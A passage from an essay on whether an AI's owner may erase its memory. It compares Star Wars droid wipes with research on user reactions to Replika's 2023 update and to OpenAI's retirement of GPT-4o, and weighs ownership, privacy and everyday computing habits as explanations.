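| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |

C-3PO and Kara do well on this list because he constantly expresses emotion, and she has a humanlike body and risks her life to protect a child. People were about 10 points less likely to choose a being that worked for a business than one meant for companionship. Memory appears only as one example of "intelligence", alongside learning and planning, so the experiment can't show how much people value a machine's memories.

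It also makes participants pick one of each pair, even if they think harming any machine is perfectly fine. The percentages therefore show which AIs people care about more, not how much they care. It doesn't take into account who owns each being.

Ownership comes up in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), which reports how people reacted to videos of humans abusing robots. The least humanlike robot was a spider-like machine with six legs. People who felt sorry for it tended to treat their sympathy as irrational, and the debate about it centred on property law. Watching a more humanlike robot, one participant imagined "a small child being bullied".

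When a machine doesn't look like someone, people may fall back on property to explain why harming it is wrong. That reasoning protects the spider robot from vandals, because they would be damaging somebody else's belongings, but it gives no grounds for objecting if the owner smashes the robot or wipes its memory.

### Replika's sudden change of character

For ethical reasons, Seo and colleagues advised against erasing someone's long-term companion to study how the person reacts. Companies have since done something similar, though they didn't intend it as an experiment.

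Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now answered "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

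For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Total posts also increased about fourfold, so the negative share rose less, from roughly a quarter to 38%. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and posts that mentioned refunds from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad and found that 40 tied the sadness to the total loss of the user's Replika.

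Yet Luka hadn't wiped anything in the Star Wars sense. It had changed how the companions behaved.

In a follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them but otherwise thought and acted as before, which presumably means it still remembered them. These users rated how much they would mourn at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for people who read that nothing had changed. When the company also offered a way back to the old version, the rating for the cold companion was 39.

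The researchers cite psychological work in which people treated a change in someone's morality or personality as a bigger break in identity than a change in memory. If film audiences judge droids the same way, they would see the memory wipe that Organa orders for C-3PO in *Revenge of the Sith* as the lesser kind of change. C-3PO is as fussy as ever in the 1977 film, and a viewer could easily feel that nothing very serious has happened to him. Locke would disagree, because he based personal identity on memory.

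### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for well over a year. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users kept their old conversations but lost the character they had been talking to, which is almost the reverse of a memory wipe. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one person who had named the chatbot. Lai (2026) quotes the line in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, an analysis of 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts,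 so they are much better evidence about devoted users than about the many people who switched to GPT-5 without complaint.

Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. The joke is a little like R2-D2's chuckle, since it invites the audience to find a machine's end funny. Wu lists it among the public statements that became linked with users' doubts about the company's attitude. People who were already fond of GPT-4o seem to have taken the light tone as a further insult, as the sympathy explanation would predict. Most cinema-goers in 2005, however, had no comparable relationship with C-3PO.

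### Mourning a loss and caring about the machine

Grief for a chatbot doesn't contradict the view that its owner may erase it, just as someone can cry over a lost wedding ring without thinking that anyone has wronged the ring.

Most of the evidence is about the user's own loss. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever, the loss of their companion scored 64 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The score was based on two statements, one about mourning the loss and one about life having less meaning "for me", so a user could agree strongly with both and still believe that Replika feels nothing. The comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English-speaking users, also describe the user's own loss. One Japanese user says they "cried all morning" and asks to be able to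 choose the old model again.

The protesters' talk of rights was also largely about users. One complaint was "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In Lai's sample, the language of rights appeared in about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, and in 52% of those that described the change as forced. Only 31 posts were in the second group, so the 52% is only a rough figure.

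Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort the demands in them. Of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or kept. About 12% made general claims about rights and welfare. That category covers humans and users as well as AIs, so the share defending the model's own welfare must be smaller, unless some posts defending it were put in other categories. Wu had not yet checked the language model's sorting of demands against human readers.

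Some users cared about the machine itself. The title of Lai's paper includes a plea to OpenAI not to "kill" GPT-4o, though people also use that word for cancelling a television series. In another post, a user asked others not to hate GPT-5, because the situation wasn't its fault. That is harder to explain as selfishness, since the user was defending GPT-4o's replacement.

Guilt is better evidence than grief that people think erasing a machine is wrong. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which Replika users felt guilty about causing their chatbot's "death" by deleting the app. These users chose to delete it, so they hadn't lost anything they wanted to keep, yet they still felt they had done wrong. They were uneasy about using an owner's power to erase, rather like Frank with his robot. It is hard to tell how common this guilt is among people who delete chatbots, because those who feel none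 have little reason to mention it.

A protest against the company can itself be a rival claim of ownership. "We paid for model choices," one GPT-4o user wrote, and Owen Lars said much the same about R2-D2. If paying customers object only because the model was theirs, they accept that an AI has an owner and dispute only who the owner is.

### Who can erase an assistant's memory

Owen bought R2-D2's body, skills and memory in a single sale, but nobody buys an assistant like ChatGPT that way. Its memory of a user consists of saved notes and past conversations. The user can delete these, but they are stored on the company's computers and have no effect unless the company's model reads them.

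The user can clear the notes, and the company can close the service. The user can also save a copy of the conversations, but not of the model. In about 3.5% of the posts with demands in Wu's data, people asked for a way to keep the model, such as permanent access to old versions or a release they could run themselves.

Even while GPT-4o was available, users didn't fully control which model they were talking to. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whatever the user had selected. The Star Wars equivalent would be if Luke could have R2-D2's memory erased whenever he liked, but the manufacturer could put a different droid in the casing overnight.

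When a service closes completely, the user may lose everything at once. Lai summarises research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate AI, a companion app that shut down. Some users described the loss as deletion and others as death. Those who thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned it as dead. Their differing views resemble the argument about C-3PO's backups.

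Regulators can also affect a companion's character. The Italian authority's order led Luka to change the character of all its companions, including those of users outside Italy, although the authority never asked for such a change.

This division of control makes the training claim harder to apply. Even if a viewer learns from Organa that an owner may erase a machine's memory, he still has to decide whether he or the company owns an assistant's memory. He can't work that out from Star Wars, because its droids have one owner at a time. If a survey asked only whether "the owner" may erase an AI, some respondents would answer about the user and others about the company.

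### How people could reach the owner's view without a film

The simplest rival explanation is that people think the machine can't be harmed. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues, 2025), 975 people rated 26 AIs and other things, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Anyone who believes that has no moral reason to hesitate before erasing its memory. Films are an unlikely source of this belief. C-3PO is frightened most of the time and Kara fights for her life, so viewers who applied what they saw to real chatbots should rate them above rocks.

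Privacy is another reason to want a machine's memory erased. An assistant's memory may include its user's illnesses, debts and love affairs, so users have good reason to want the power to delete it. European data protection law also gives people the right, in many circumstances, to make a company erase what it holds about them. People who insist on this right say the memory is theirs to erase because it is about them, and they would say the same of a paper file. They will sound as if they accept the training claim, but their reason doesn't depend on it.

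The two reasons, neither of which depends on what the robot would prefer, lead to different conclusions when someone buys a used home robot. A buyer who thinks like Owen will think he may keep or erase the previous family's memories as he pleases, because he owns the robot now. A buyer who cares about privacy will think he ought to erase them for the family's sake, and that he shouldn't look at them first.

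Everyday experience with computers is another influence. People clear their browsing history, reformat disks and reset phones before selling them, all without harming the device. They had these habits long before chatbots, and clearing a chatbot's memory from a settings page is much more like them than like anything in Star Wars. The two influences would be hard to separate in a survey, because almost everyone who has seen the films has also used a computer.

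Spiky compared droid wipes with Windows 98, using a computer he knew to make sense of a droid. This is a small piece of evidence that people's experience with computers can shape how they understand films. The training claim depends on influence in the other direction, with people using droids from films to make sense of real computers.
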